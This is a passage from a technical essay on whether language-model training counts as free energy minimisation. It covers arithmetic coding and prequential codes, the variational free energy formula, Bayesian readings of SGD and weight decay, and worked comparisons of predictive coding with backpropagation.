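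Most probabilities are not powers of one half, but arithmetic coding can handle them. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the string "AIXI". The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The model gives the letter A a probability of 0.45, so the encoder keeps the part from 0 to 0.45. After A, the model gives I a probability of 0.6, so the encoder keeps 60 per cent of that interval, from 0.09 to 0.36. After the last letter, the width of the interval equals the probability of the whole string. The encoder then sends enough binary digits to identify the interval, seven in this case. The number of digits exceeds the total surprisal by at most two bits, which is negligible for a long text. A receiver with the same model can retrace the steps and recover the string.

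The link between probability and code length goes back to Claude Shannon's work in 1948. Delétang and colleagues inferred from this link that language model training uses "a maximum-compression objective", and they tested large models as compressors. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, reduced a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 8.3 per cent of their original size, compared with 32.3 per cent for the common program gzip. But the model itself takes up 140 billion bytes, at two bytes per weight, and when the researchers included those bytes, the total was 140 times the size of the original text.

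Chinchilla's training data may also have included much of Wikipedia, and later tests use newer text to reduce this problem. Tan and colleagues collected 7,000 samples in 14 categories for their July 2026 test. Gemma-4-31B's ideal code length averaged 6.00 per cent of the original size, ranging from 3.16 per cent for C++ to 9.17 per cent for fiction, again without counting the weights. *Uncheatable Eval* also fits a curve to compression against model size, which levels off at about 5.3 per cent. We shouldn't read that level as the entropy of text, because it depends on the models used to fit the curve. It dropped to 5.0 per cent when the researchers fitted only the best model at each size, and a better kind of model could lower it again.

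Those figures are theoretical code lengths. *Nacrith* (2026) describes a working compressor built around a language model with 135 million weights. The compressor reduced a British government report, published a year after the model's release, to 9.0 per cent of its original size. On a megabyte of Wikipedia, storing the probabilities more precisely cut the output from 1.817 to 1.300 bits per byte without changing the language model.

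The number of bits needed to send the weights matters for interpreting the training loss. A low loss on a book means little if the network has memorised the book, since the receiver would need the network to decode the message. One way to count these bits is to use a two-part code, which sends the weights first and then the text. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a prequential code, which sends no weights. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and the same training program. The sender encodes the first piece of data with the untrained network, and both sides then train on that piece. The sender encodes the second piece with the updated network, and the process repeats for the rest of the data. The two networks stay identical because they go through the same training steps.

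The length of this code is the sum of the network's losses on each piece of data, measured before it trains on that piece. Any training program that goes through its data once already calculates these losses. In microgpt's run, the loss per token starts near 4.75 bits and ends near 3.42, and the total over the 1,000 names is the length of a code from which a receiver could recover the names and the final weights. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that the method also works when the network trains on batches, provided that the sender encodes the whole batch before the update. The total depends on the order of the data.

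Finzi and colleagues use the same sum to estimate how much a network has learned. They subtract the code length the data would have under the final network, which leaves the area between the loss curve and its final level. This area is near zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for very simple data, because the loss falls at once. They warn that this estimate is a heuristic. Yang and colleagues found that a closely related quantity correlated at more than 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance, though their experiments used labelled images rather than text.

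### A fixed corpus and repeated passes

When training repeats the same text, the network is predicting text that has already shaped its weights. The losses are still surprisals, but their sum is no longer the length of a code unless it also includes the bits needed to send the weights.

The decomposition still holds, but r must be defined differently. Levine takes r to be the true distribution of human writing, which training can only estimate from samples. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) proves the same identity for the empirical distribution, meaning the frequencies in the training data. In a corpus of a million different documents, each document has an empirical probability of one in a million, so the entropy is only about 20 bits per document, enough to identify which document it is. The rest of the surprisal is divergence,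 which a large enough network could remove by memorising the corpus.

Doing so can make predictions of new text worse. Suppose a corpus contains only four draws from the earlier distribution: A, A, A and B. After many passes, a model might give the four possible tokens probabilities of 0.74, 0.24, 0.01 and 0.01. Its loss on the corpus would be 0.84 bits per token, far below the true entropy of 1.75 bits. Its expected loss on new text would be 2.39 bits per token, worse than the 2 bits of the model that had learned nothing. With further passes, its expected loss on new text would keep rising as its loss on the corpus fell.

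Training on a fixed corpus therefore always lowers surprisal in the sense the objective claim requires, but only on that corpus. The prediction-error principle concerns input that has not yet arrived, so it should be compared with the loss on text the network has not trained on, whether that text comes from the first pass through the corpus or from a separate test set.

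## Variational free energy and language model training

The next-token loss is a surprisal, but the free energy principle is about variational free energy, which depends on a belief as well as the data. To find out whether training lowers variational free energy, we need to know its formula and decide what in a language model could count as the belief.

### The formula and its two readings

Let x be an observation and z a latent variable. A generative model gives a probability p(x, z) to the two together, and q(z) is a belief about z, which can be any probability distribution over its possible values. The variational free energy is

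F = E_q[log q(z) − log p(x, z)],

where E_q is the average over the values of z, each weighted by its probability under q.

We can write p(x, z) as p(x) times p(z | x), where p(z | x) is the exact posterior, the belief that Bayes' rule gives to someone who has seen x. Since log p(x) is the same for every z, it comes out of the average:

F = −log p(x) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z | x)).

The second term, the divergence of the belief from the exact posterior, is what makes free energy an upper bound on surprisal.

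We can also write p(x, z) as p(z) times p(x | z), where p(z) is the prior, the model's belief before the observation. This gives

F = KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) − E_q[log p(x | z)].

Researchers call the divergence from the prior "complexity" and the average of log p(x | z) "accuracy". A belief has low free energy if it makes the observation probable without moving far from the prior.

For example, suppose an observation has two possible causes, which are equally likely beforehand. One gives the observation a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. The overall probability is 0.5, so the surprisal is 0.693 nats (a nat is the unit of surprisal in natural logarithms). The exact posterior is (0.8, 0.2). Three possible beliefs compare as follows:

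| Belief about the two causes | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy | Excess over surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | −0.916 | 0.916 | 0.223 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.193 | −0.500 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.693 | −0.223 | 0.916 | 0.223 |

In this example, someone who ignores the observation does exactly as badly as someone who becomes certain of the more likely of the two causes.

With two causes we can calculate the surprisal directly and don't need the bound. But a model with a thousand two-valued causes has more combinations than any computer could add up, whereas we can estimate F by drawing samples from q. (Predictive coding makes F easier still, by assuming bell curves that turn it into a sum of weighted squared errors.)

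Revising the belief reduces only the gap between free energy and surprisal. As *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) points out, the surprisal of a fixed set of observations stays the same while a system improves its belief about them. Lowering the surprisal requires changing the generative model or, as in active inference, the observations.

### A model with no belief to improve

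A standard language model computes its hidden activations deterministically from the text and its weights. Given "So long and thanks for", it calculates the probability of "all" directly from those activations. It doesn't need to sum over the possible values of an unobserved variable, and it doesn't maintain a distribution q over them.

We can still make the calculation fit the formula by letting z be the activations. The preceding text determines z, so the prior puts all its probability on one value. Seeing the next token can't change this, so the posterior equals the prior, and we can set q equal to both. Complexity and the gap are then both zero, and F equals the surprisal of the next token.

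Language model training is arguably a limiting case of free energy minimisation. The definition of free energy allows the belief to be exact, and x is real text, unlike the imaginary bell. Anyone who accepts the general formula should therefore accept that it covers this case.

But the formula adds nothing new. Free energy equals surprisal for every setting of the weights, so no fact about a training run could show that it lowers one and not the other. Free energy is distinct from surprisal in that it penalises moving away from the prior and holding an inexact belief, but here both penalties are zero by construction. The objective claim is true of the next-token loss in this sense, but that does not support the process claim.

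The latent variable might be in the source of the text instead. Suppose a source picks one of our two causes at random and then uses it to generate a whole sequence. After one occurrence of x, the probability of another is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A network trained on many such sequences will lower its loss by learning to output 0.68 at that point. It might do so by representing the posterior (0.8, 0.2) or just by storing how often x follows x.

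The loss doesn't show whether a network represents a posterior. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) argues that tests on natural language can't show this either, because nobody knows the true posterior for ordinary text. It therefore uses artificial tasks with a known posterior and too many possible inputs to memorise. If a network represents a posterior in such a task, it learned to do so, since the loss contains no term for it. Some other models, such as variational autoencoders and the diffusion models that generate images, do have latent variables in their training objective.

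### Treating the weights as the latent variable

There is another candidate for z in a language model: the weights. Nobody observes the right weights, and the training text is evidence about them. In 1993 Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp published a way to keep neural networks simple by limiting the information in their weights. They gave each weight a mean and a spread instead of an exact value. A sender needs fewer bits to describe a weight if a rough value will do, so their method minimises the cost of describing the noisy weights plus the cost of describing the data with their help. That sum is a free energy:

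F = KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)) + E_q[−log p(D | w)],

where D is the whole training set, p(w) is a prior over weights and q(w) is the current belief about them.

In 1998, Radford Neal and Hinton studied the EM algorithm, a standard method for fitting models with latent variables. It alternates between working out a belief about those variables and adjusting the model's parameters. They showed that both steps lower the same free energy, and that neither has to be completed before the other begins. In their basic scheme, q covers the latent variables but not the parameters, which are single values. Hinton and van Camp had included the weights in q.

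Whether q includes the weights changes what training does to surprisal. If it doesn't, each weight setting is a different model, and training lowers the surprisal of the text by moving to a better one. If it does, there is only one model, and the probability it gives the text is an average over all weight settings, weighted by the prior. Training can't change that average, so the surprisal of the text stays fixed, and training can lower free energy only by bringing q closer to the posterior.

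Ordinary training often includes weight decay, which resembles a prior. It shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. In plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. This penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior, a bell curve centred on zero, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes. With a standard deviation of 1, for example, a weight of 1 adds a penalty of 0.5 nats and a weight of 2 adds 2 nats. Increasing the weight from 1 to 2 therefore lowers the overall loss only if it reduces the total surprisal of the data by more than 1.5 nats.

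The correspondence is looser in practice. Developers usually add the penalty to the average loss, not the total. With n tokens, multiplying both by n recovers the total surprisal and gives an implied prior with variance 1/(2nλ). With the same λ, a corpus ten times as large therefore implies a prior with a tenth of the variance, but a prior shouldn't depend on how much data will follow. AdamW, a version of Adam common in language model training, shrinks the weights separately from the rescaled gradient step, so it doesn't generally correspond to any fixed Gaussian prior. The usefulness of weight decay isn't good evidence for the Bayesian reading either. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) found that weight decay can improve results even when a network sees each example only once and so has no repeated data to overfit. It may help by making optimisation easier.

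### Why one set of weights is not a belief

Training with such a penalty finds the single most probable weight setting, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Treating this estimate as a belief q with all its probability on one point makes the free energy infinite, and so useless as a bound, because complexity grows without limit as q narrows. For a weight with a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 1, a belief centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a complexity of 1.8 nats. At 0.01 the complexity is 4.1 nats, and each further tenfold narrowing adds another 2.3 nats.

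MAP training can still be treated as approximate gradient descent on the free energy F if q is a very narrow bell curve with a fixed width and training moves only its centre. The term in F that penalises narrowness is then large but constant, so it doesn't affect the gradient, and the gradient of F is almost the same as that of the penalised loss. Because the width is fixed in advance, training doesn't estimate the uncertainty in each weight.

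Language model training and traditional predictive coding both use point estimates. Rao and colleagues note that traditional predictive coding finds a MAP estimate of the hidden causes, while variational inference aims for the full posterior. But Rao and Ballard's network estimates hidden causes afresh for each image, whereas language model training produces one estimate of the weights for the entire corpus.

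Researchers can train language models with an actual distribution q over the weights. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) does this with an optimiser called IVON, which learns a mean and a variance for every weight. It trains three models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 49.2 billion tokens and compares them with the same models trained by AdamW. IVON lowered perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) from 18.1 to 17.9 for a model with 125 million weights, from 14.5 to 14.1 for one with 355 million, and from 13.0 to 12.6 for one with 773 million. These are reductions in the loss of 0.01 to 0.03 nats per token. Averaging the predictions of enough networks drawn from q, which isn't possible with a single set of weights, improved the results further.

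The method also has settings with no counterpart in ordinary training. One is the "effective sample size", which controls how strongly the data count relative to the prior. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) sets it to ten billion when using IVON to pretrain another model with 125 million weights. Researchers who want a posterior more often add it after training. *From Global to Local* (2025) describes methods that do this in language models of up to 100 million weights. They first train the network in the standard way, then sample other weight values near the result.

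### Does gradient noise produce a belief?

A bolder proposal is that ordinary training already performs variational inference. The 2025 survey *No Intelligence Without Statistics* concludes that stochastic gradient descent is "a form of approximate Bayesian inference", but it says earlier that this holds only under certain conditions.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of data at each step. Because these estimates vary from batch to batch, the weights keep jittering around a minimum if the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, stays constant. Over a long time, the weights are at some settings more often than others, and we can treat this distribution as q.

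Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out when this q resembles the posterior. They make four assumptions:

1. The noise in the gradient is Gaussian.
2. Its size and shape are about the same throughout the region the weights visit.
3. The steps are small enough to treat the motion as continuous.
4. The loss in that region is shaped like a bowl, curving upwards in every direction.

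Under these assumptions, q is a Gaussian centred on the minimum. Its width depends on the learning rate, so we can choose the rate that brings q closest to the posterior. For a single weight, the best rate is 2S/(NC), where S is the batch size, N is the number of examples and C is the variance of the gradient across examples. With batches of 100 from a million examples and a C of 4, the best rate is 0.00005. At twice that rate, q has twice the variance of the posterior.

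In this analysis, SGD samples from the posterior because someone has tuned it to do so. Mandt and colleagues present this tuned SGD as an inference method that takes little computation, illustrate it on linear and logistic regression, and contrast it with the usual use of SGD to find a point estimate. They also say their assumptions often fail early in training, before the weights get near a minimum.

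Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, dropped the bowl-shaped loss and asked what SGD minimises in general. They still assume that the weights settle into a unique long-run distribution, and they place a condition on the part of the motion that circulates without going downhill. Their answer is

E_q[Φ(w)] − (η/2b) H(q),

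where η is the learning rate, b is the batch size and H(q) is the entropy of q, which is larger the more widely the weights spread. This has the form of a free energy with a uniform prior. But Φ is not the training loss. The two match only if the gradient noise is equally strong in every direction, and in the small image networks that Chaudhari and Soatto measured, nearly all the noise lay in 0.3 to 2 per cent of the directions. They conclude that SGD performs variational inference "for a different loss than the one used to compute the gradients".

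This result somewhat resembles the imaginary bell. Chaudhari and Soatto define Φ as minus the logarithm of the long-run distribution, times a constant, and any distribution minimises a free energy constructed from it in this way. Their result is more informative than the bell because they also derive Φ from the gradients and their noise. But it supports a claim about Φ, not about the surprisal of the training data.

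Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) later tested the thermodynamic version of the idea in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*. They propose that SGD with a fixed learning rate minimises U − TS, where U is the average training loss, S is the entropy of the weights and T is a temperature that rises with the learning rate. They trained small image networks for 1.6 million steps at many different rates and estimated the entropy from the distances between the weight settings that each run visited. For each rate, they then calculated the temperature at which that rate would give the lowest U − TS. Finding such a temperature is not very informative by itself, because some value will often fit. But in networks too small to memorise their data, the temperature rose steadily with the learning rate, as they proposed. In larger networks at low rates, it fell towards zero, and SGD simply minimised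 the loss.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues consider many large foundation models too small to memorise their data, so the rising temperature may be the relevant result for language models. But a rising temperature doesn't make q a Bayesian posterior. With a uniform prior and a loss averaged over n examples, the posterior minimises U − TS only if T is exactly 1/n, and ordinary training doesn't set T to that value.

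Two papers from 2026 question the physics behind these results. The usual analysis treats the weights under SGD as a particle that random forces push around a fixed landscape. In *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026) argue that each new batch changes the landscape itself, and that the usual analysis leaves out effects of this at realistic step sizes. In their simplest example, the loss has a single weight and its curvature varies from batch to batch. When the curvature has a mean of 1 and a variance of 3.5, and the learning rate is 0.5, the variance of the weight grows by 12.5 per cent at every step, whereas the usual analysis predicts that the weight settles into a stable spread. They also find that in directions where the loss is nearly flat, the weights keep drifting and have no long-run distribution. They report experiments on vision and language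 models in which the weights drift in these directions and stay confined in others. The q in the earlier results is the long-run distribution of the weights, so it doesn't exist if the weights keep drifting.

Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026) derive another "effective free energy" in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*. It is the loss plus η/4 times the squared length of the loss gradient, where η is the step size. To a first approximation, gradient descent behaves like a continuous descent on this quantity. It contains no belief or prior, so it shares little with Friston's free energy except the name. They also warn against equating the learning rate with temperature. In a small transformer trained with Adam to reverse sequences of 16 tokens, a higher learning rate made the updates fluctuate less, whereas a higher temperature would make them fluctuate more.

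Large language model training departs from the theory's assumptions in other ways too. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes standard training as using Adam or AdamW with a learning rate that changes during the run, whereas the theory mostly concerns plain SGD at a constant rate. Chaudhari and Soatto acknowledge that real training makes only a few passes through the data, but in one experiment they ran a small network for 100,000 passes to study its long-run behaviour. Vyas and colleagues tested whether the noise matters in a single pass by training a small GPT-2 on web text. Noisier training eventually gave better results when the network saw the same data repeatedly, but in a single pass, less noise gave a lower loss after the same number of steps. When they reduced the noise partway through, the loss quickly dropped and then followed the curve of a run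 that had little noise from the start. In this setting, the noise seems to be a drawback that developers accept because small batches need less computation.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics makes training sample from a posterior by adding the right amount of random noise to every step. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) matches this method to Bayesian inference term by term and finds that the variance of the prior is the temperature divided by the strength of the weight decay. So weight decay doesn't determine a prior until we also know the temperature. We also can't treat noiseless training as the same procedure with zero noise. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains that a noisy process, given unlimited time, can leave any region of weights and reach the posterior, while a process without noise may remain stuck where it first settled.

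### Training speed and model evidence

If the weights are inside q, the surprisal of the whole training set is fixed by the model and the data. Statisticians call the corresponding probability, p(D), the model evidence or marginal likelihood, and use it to compare models. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (Lyle, Schut and colleagues, 2020) connects the marginal likelihood to how fast a model learns.

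p(D) is the probability of the first item, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The surprisal of the whole set is therefore the sum of the surprisals of the items, each predicted from the ones before it. Suppose the two causes in our example are two possible weight settings, and x occurs twice. The first x has a probability of 0.5 and the second, given the first, 0.68, so the surprisals are 0.693 and 0.386 and the total is 1.079. A model that predicts well after few examples has a small total, and therefore high evidence.

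These predictions average over the whole posterior, whereas a network in training has only one set of weights at a time. If we draw a single setting from the current posterior for each prediction, the expected surprisals are 0.916, which is the free energy of the belief (0.5, 0.5) in the table, and 0.500. Their total, 1.417, exceeds the surprisal of the data by 0.338. Lyle and colleagues prove that this excess equals the sum of the KL divergences between each posterior and the next. The sum of losses is therefore an upper bound on the surprisal of the data, and the bound is looser the more each item changes the belief.

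The bound requires weights drawn from the posterior at every stage. Gradient descent can produce them for linear models, and for certain networks in the limit of infinite width, if training restarts for each new item from random weights drawn from the prior and runs to convergence on the data so far. A language model instead takes one step per batch and never restarts from fresh weights. Lyle and colleagues only conjecture that a similar relationship holds for networks trained by SGD. They support the conjecture with results from small image classifiers, where a lower sum of training losses went with a lower loss on test data.

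The term "training speed" can also be misleading. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reports the objection that a model can converge in fewer steps and still have lower evidence, because the evidence also counts the early predictions. Suppose one model has losses of 9, 1, 1 and 1 on four items, and another has 3, 3, 2 and 1. The first model reaches a loss of 1 sooner, but its total loss is 12 compared with 9 for the second, so it has lower evidence.

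Evidence depends only on the model, its prior and the data. In ordinary gradient descent, halving the learning rate changes the sum of the training losses, so the sum can't be the evidence for the network in both runs. The sum is the length of the prequential code, so in a single pass it is the exact surprisal of the text under the starting weights and training program together, again with no q. Gradient steps don't directly minimise this sum, because each batch's loss is added before the weights change. Developers can lower it, however, by trying several learning rates or architectures and keeping the one that learns fastest.

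## Predictive coding compared with backpropagation

Training a language model with backpropagation compares predictions with observations only at the output. Each hidden layer receives a signal that measures how sensitive the loss is to that layer's activity. In a predictive coding network, every hidden layer has its own prediction and error. Under some conditions, the two algorithms change a network's weights by exactly the same amounts. To judge whether this makes backpropagation a form of predictive coding, we need to know what the conditions are and whether language model training meets them.

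### The algorithm

Rao and Ballard's network learned from unlabelled images. When each input comes with a correct answer, researchers usually train a predictive coding network by having each layer predict the next, from input to output. For a language model, the input would be the text so far and the answer would be the next token.

If xₗ₋₁ is the activity of one layer, its prediction for the next layer is f(Wₗxₗ₋₁), where Wₗ is the set of weights between them and f is a fixed function. The next layer's error is its actual activity minus this prediction:

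εₗ = xₗ − f(Wₗxₗ₋₁).

The network's energy is half the sum of the squared errors, E = ½ Σ ‖εₗ‖². Apart from constants, it equals a variational free energy if each layer's activity in the generative model follows a Gaussian distribution centred on its predicted value and the belief about the hidden activity is very sharply peaked.

A training step goes as follows:

1. The program sets the first layer to the input and the last layer to the correct answer, and holds them there.
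2. With the weights fixed, it adjusts the hidden activities over and over to lower the energy, until they settle.
3. With the activities fixed, it changes every weight once to lower the same energy.

While the network settles, two forces pull on each hidden layer's activity, one towards the value that the previous layer predicts and the other towards values that would improve the layer's own prediction of the next layer. Once these forces balance, the change to a weight depends only on the activity of the unit it comes from, the error of the unit it leads to, and the slope of f at that second unit, so researchers call the rule local.

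Backpropagation has no settling phase. A forward pass computes the activities, and a single backward pass computes the sensitivities without changing the hidden activities. Innocenti (2025), in *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, explains that the update to any weight depends on information from all the layers after it. This is one reason many neuroscientists doubt that the brain uses backpropagation and are interested in predictive coding as an alternative.

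### An example with two weights

The smallest network that shows the difference has one input, one hidden unit and one output, with no function f. Let the input be 1, both weights 1 and the correct answer 3.

In the forward pass, the hidden activity is 1 and the output is 1, which is 2 too low. The loss, if defined as half the squared error, is also 2. Increasing either weight by a small amount increases the output by that amount, because the hidden activity and the second weight are both 1. Backpropagation therefore gives each weight an update of 2, before multiplication by the learning rate.

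Predictive coding holds the output at 3 and lets the hidden activity z change. The energy is ½(z − 1)² + ½(3 − z)². The energy starts at 2, the same as the loss, because the hidden error is zero when z is 1. If each settling step moves z by a tenth of the slope, z goes from 1 to 1.2, 1.36 and 1.49, and reaches 1.99 after 20 steps. It settles at 2, halfway between 1, the value predicted from the input, and 3, the value that would predict the output correctly. Both errors and the energy are then 1. The first weight's update is the hidden error times the input, 1 × 1 = 1, and the second weight's update is the output error times the settled hidden activity, 1 × 2 = 2.

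Predictive coding therefore gives updates of (1, 2) and backpropagation gives (2, 2). With a learning rate of one half, predictive coding changes the weights to 1.5 and 2, and the network's next output is exactly 3. Backpropagation changes both weights to 2, and the output overshoots to 4. Backpropagation calculates each weight's update as if the other weight will stay the same, so the two changes together overcorrect the error. A smaller learning rate would avoid the overshoot.

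### When the updates agree

In 2017, James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed that predictive coding can approximate backpropagation's updates. The approximation is good when the settled activities stay close to their forward-pass values, so that nearly all the error remains at the output. We can arrange this in the example by giving the output error a precision of 0.01, so that the answer has little effect on the hidden unit. The hidden activity then settles at about 1.02. Both updates are about a hundred times smaller than backpropagation's, but multiplying them by 100 gives 1.98 and 2.02.

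Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks*, explain why this works. At equilibrium, each layer's error equals the next layer's error multiplied by the slopes of the connection between them. Backpropagation uses the same recursion but evaluates the slopes at the forward-pass activities, whereas predictive coding evaluates them at the settled activities. The errors therefore get closer to backpropagation's sensitivities as the settled activities get closer to the forward-pass activities.

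Song and colleagues (2020) obtained exact equality with backpropagation by changing the timing of the weight updates. Their method updates each layer's weights when the error signal first reaches that layer, rather than after the network settles. In the example, the output error starts at 2 and the hidden activity at 1, so the second weight's update is 2. A settling step of size 1 then moves the hidden activity to 3, which gives it an error of 2, and the first weight's update is also 2. The second weight must be updated before this step, because the step reduces the output error to zero and an update right after it would leave the weight unchanged. If settling continued at this step size, the hidden activity would alternate between 3 and 1 forever.

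Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) extended predictive coding's approximation of backpropagation from simple stacks of layers to arbitrary computation graphs, which include any network built from differentiable operations. This matters for language models, whose layers contain many different operations. Their result relies on a change to the algorithm called the fixed prediction assumption.

### What the fixed prediction assumption changes

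Rosenbaum (2021), in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*, reviewed these results and tested how much depends on that assumption. He first implemented what he calls a strict interpretation of predictive coding, in which predictions change along with the activities during settling, as they do in the algorithm above. A five-layer network trained this way learned to classify handwritten digits about as accurately as one trained by backpropagation, though its weight updates did not match the true gradients. More settling steps brought the updates close to the gradients in the last two layers but not in the first two. When he used strict predictive coding to train a larger network to classify colour photographs, the loss kept growing.

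Under the fixed prediction assumption, the program computes every prediction once, in the forward pass, and does not revise it while the activities settle. The output error also keeps its initial value, which is 2 in our example, so the hidden activity settles at 3, where its own error is also 2. Both updates are then 2, as in backpropagation. Rosenbaum shows that if such a network settles completely, its errors and weight updates always equal those of backpropagation.

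| Procedure | Hidden activity | First weight's update | Second weight's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Predictive coding, fully settled | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Weak pull from the answer, updates × 100 | 1.02 | 1.98 | 2.02 |
| Weights updated as the signal arrives | 1, then 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Fixed predictions | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The procedure that produces this equality is hard to call free energy minimisation. With a hidden activity of 3, the original energy is ½(3 − 1)² + ½(3 − 3)² = 2, the same as before settling began, whereas true settling would have lowered it to 1. Rosenbaum notes that formal derivations of predictive coding from variational inference do not produce the fixed prediction assumption, though he allows that another probabilistic model might. Potter and Rhodes (2026), in *Learning Long-Range Dependencies with Temporal Predictive Coding*, avoid the assumption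 in their experiments partly because the settled activity would no longer approximate the model's posterior. In our example, the posterior for the hidden activity is a bell curve centred on 2, so a network that settles at 3 has a worse estimate than one that minimises the energy by settling at 2.

The assumption also makes precision irrelevant to learning in the hidden layers. If we give the hidden error a precision of 4, the hidden activity moves only to 1.5, but the weighted error is still 4 × 0.5 = 2. Rosenbaum proves that this cancellation happens in general, however the program estimates the precisions. Predictive processing theories give precision a central role in deciding which errors matter, so this version of predictive coding leaves out much of what those theories propose.

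The correspondence is closest, and least informative, when the settling steps have size 1. Each hidden error then stays at zero until the signal arrives from the next layer, jumps to the sensitivity that backpropagation would compute, and never changes again. The program goes through all the layers on every step, but only one layer's error changes at a time, so removing the idle operations leaves the standard backward pass. The program uses the hidden activities only to compute the errors. Rosenbaum concludes that any neural machinery capable of running this algorithm could run backpropagation directly, and questions whether the predictive coding version is any more biologically plausible.

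Predictive coding is also slower on ordinary hardware. The photograph classifier, which had about 4.6 million weights, took 58 seconds to train with backpropagation. Fixed-prediction predictive coding took 848 seconds, using 20 settling steps of size 0.1. With steps of size 1, the network needed only as many steps as it had layers, which reduced the time to 300 seconds.

### Errors that do not track surprise

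If the hidden errors equal sensitivities, they should be large where the activity affects the answer, whether or not anything there is unexpected. Rosenbaum tested this on VGG-19, an image classifier with about 144 million weights that others had trained by backpropagation. He gave it a picture of a triceratops with the correct label, which matched the network's classification. The errors were largest on the triceratops, even though the label would lead one to expect a triceratops in the picture.

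The errors did grow when the label didn't match the network's prediction. For another image, the network gave "carousel" a probability of 0.9991 and "bald eagle" less than one in ten million. When Rosenbaum supplied "bald eagle" as the correct label, the errors became much larger overall, especially around the bird's white head. So the errors depend on both how wrong the answer is and how strongly each part of the image affects it. These are only a few illustrative images, and a network trained by predictive coding might have given different results. But the fixed-prediction and strict versions produced similar patterns.

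For the same reason, it is hard to tell the two algorithms apart using a hidden unit that its neighbours predict badly but that has no effect on the output. In supervised predictive coding, the only influence on such a unit pulls its activity towards the predicted value, so the activity settles there and the error is zero. Backpropagation also gives the unit a sensitivity of zero. The test works only when something holds the badly predicted activity in place, as the image does at the bottom of Rao and Ballard's network.

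### Wide networks

The results so far rely on either artificially keeping the activities near their forward-pass values or changing the algorithm. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) shows that the strict algorithm can approach backpropagation without either step if the network's width (the number of units in each layer) is much larger than its depth.

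They start from a formula for linear networks, which have no function f. Once the activities of such a network have settled, its energy is

E* = L/s,

where L is the ordinary squared-error loss and s depends only on the weights. For one output and one hidden layer, s is 1 plus the sum of the squared output weights. In our example s = 1 + 1² = 2, so the loss of 2 gives a settled energy of 1. The slopes of L/s also give the updates we found, (1, 2). Dividing the loss by s halves both of backpropagation's updates to 1, and the second weight gets an additional 1 because raising it increases s.

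The settled energy is therefore related to the loss, but it is not the same objective, nor is it quite the surprisal of the answer. In the generative model behind our example, the answer follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a variance of s, so its surprisal is L/s + ½ log(2πs), or about 2.27. Predictive coding leaves out the second term because it uses a single value for the hidden activity. If we change the first weight to 0.1 and the second to 10, the network still outputs 1 and its loss is still 2, but s rises to 101. The energy falls from 1 to 0.02, while the surprisal rises to 3.25. A strict predictive coding network could thus lower its energy without predicting any better.

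Millidge and colleagues argue that strict predictive coding converges to the same minima as backpropagation. I think the formula for linear networks shows that this claim needs a qualification. If a network can fit every answer exactly, the loss and the energy reach zero together. But if noise in the data keeps the loss above zero, the energy can keep falling after the loss has reached its minimum, because s can still grow.

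These discrepancies disappear when s is close to 1. Innocenti and colleagues prove that this happens in wide networks if developers scale the initial weights, outputs and learning rates so that neither the activities nor their changes during training vanish or explode as width increases. For a single hidden layer of N units, s then starts at about 1 + 1/N, or 1.001 for a thousand units. It is this close to 1 because many units contribute to correcting the output, so each needs to move only slightly from its forward-pass value. Each further layer adds a similar amount to s. The difference between the two algorithms' gradients, as a fraction of the size of backpropagation's gradient, is therefore on the order of depth divided by width.

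With the default initialisation in common software, which does not meet the scaling condition, s does not approach 1 as the network gets wider, and the two algorithms generally compute different gradients. Innocenti and colleagues also say that other ways of scaling a network might keep it stable without making predictive coding converge to backpropagation.

Their proofs cover linear networks whose activities have settled completely, so they tested nonlinear networks by experiment. They measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. It was close to 1 in wide networks, including image classifiers and small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The transformers had 12 blocks and learned to predict the next character in a small collection of Shakespeare's writing. The energy was the sum of a squared error for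 each block and the usual cross-entropy loss for the next character. Before the activities settle, the squared errors are all zero, so the energy equals the loss of an ordinary language model.

Cosine similarity is a lenient measure, since it ignores the size of the updates. Even in our two-weight example, where one update is half what backpropagation gives, the similarity is 0.95. The transformer experiment also differs from normal training. Innocenti and colleagues removed layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within a layer, because they found that it broke the convergence to backpropagation. Attention is not local, since it combines information from different positions in the text by comparing pairs of tokens across the whole sequence. Each block contains several operations but has only one squared error, so predictive coding replaces backpropagation only between blocks, and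 the program still needs the chain rule to calculate slopes inside them.

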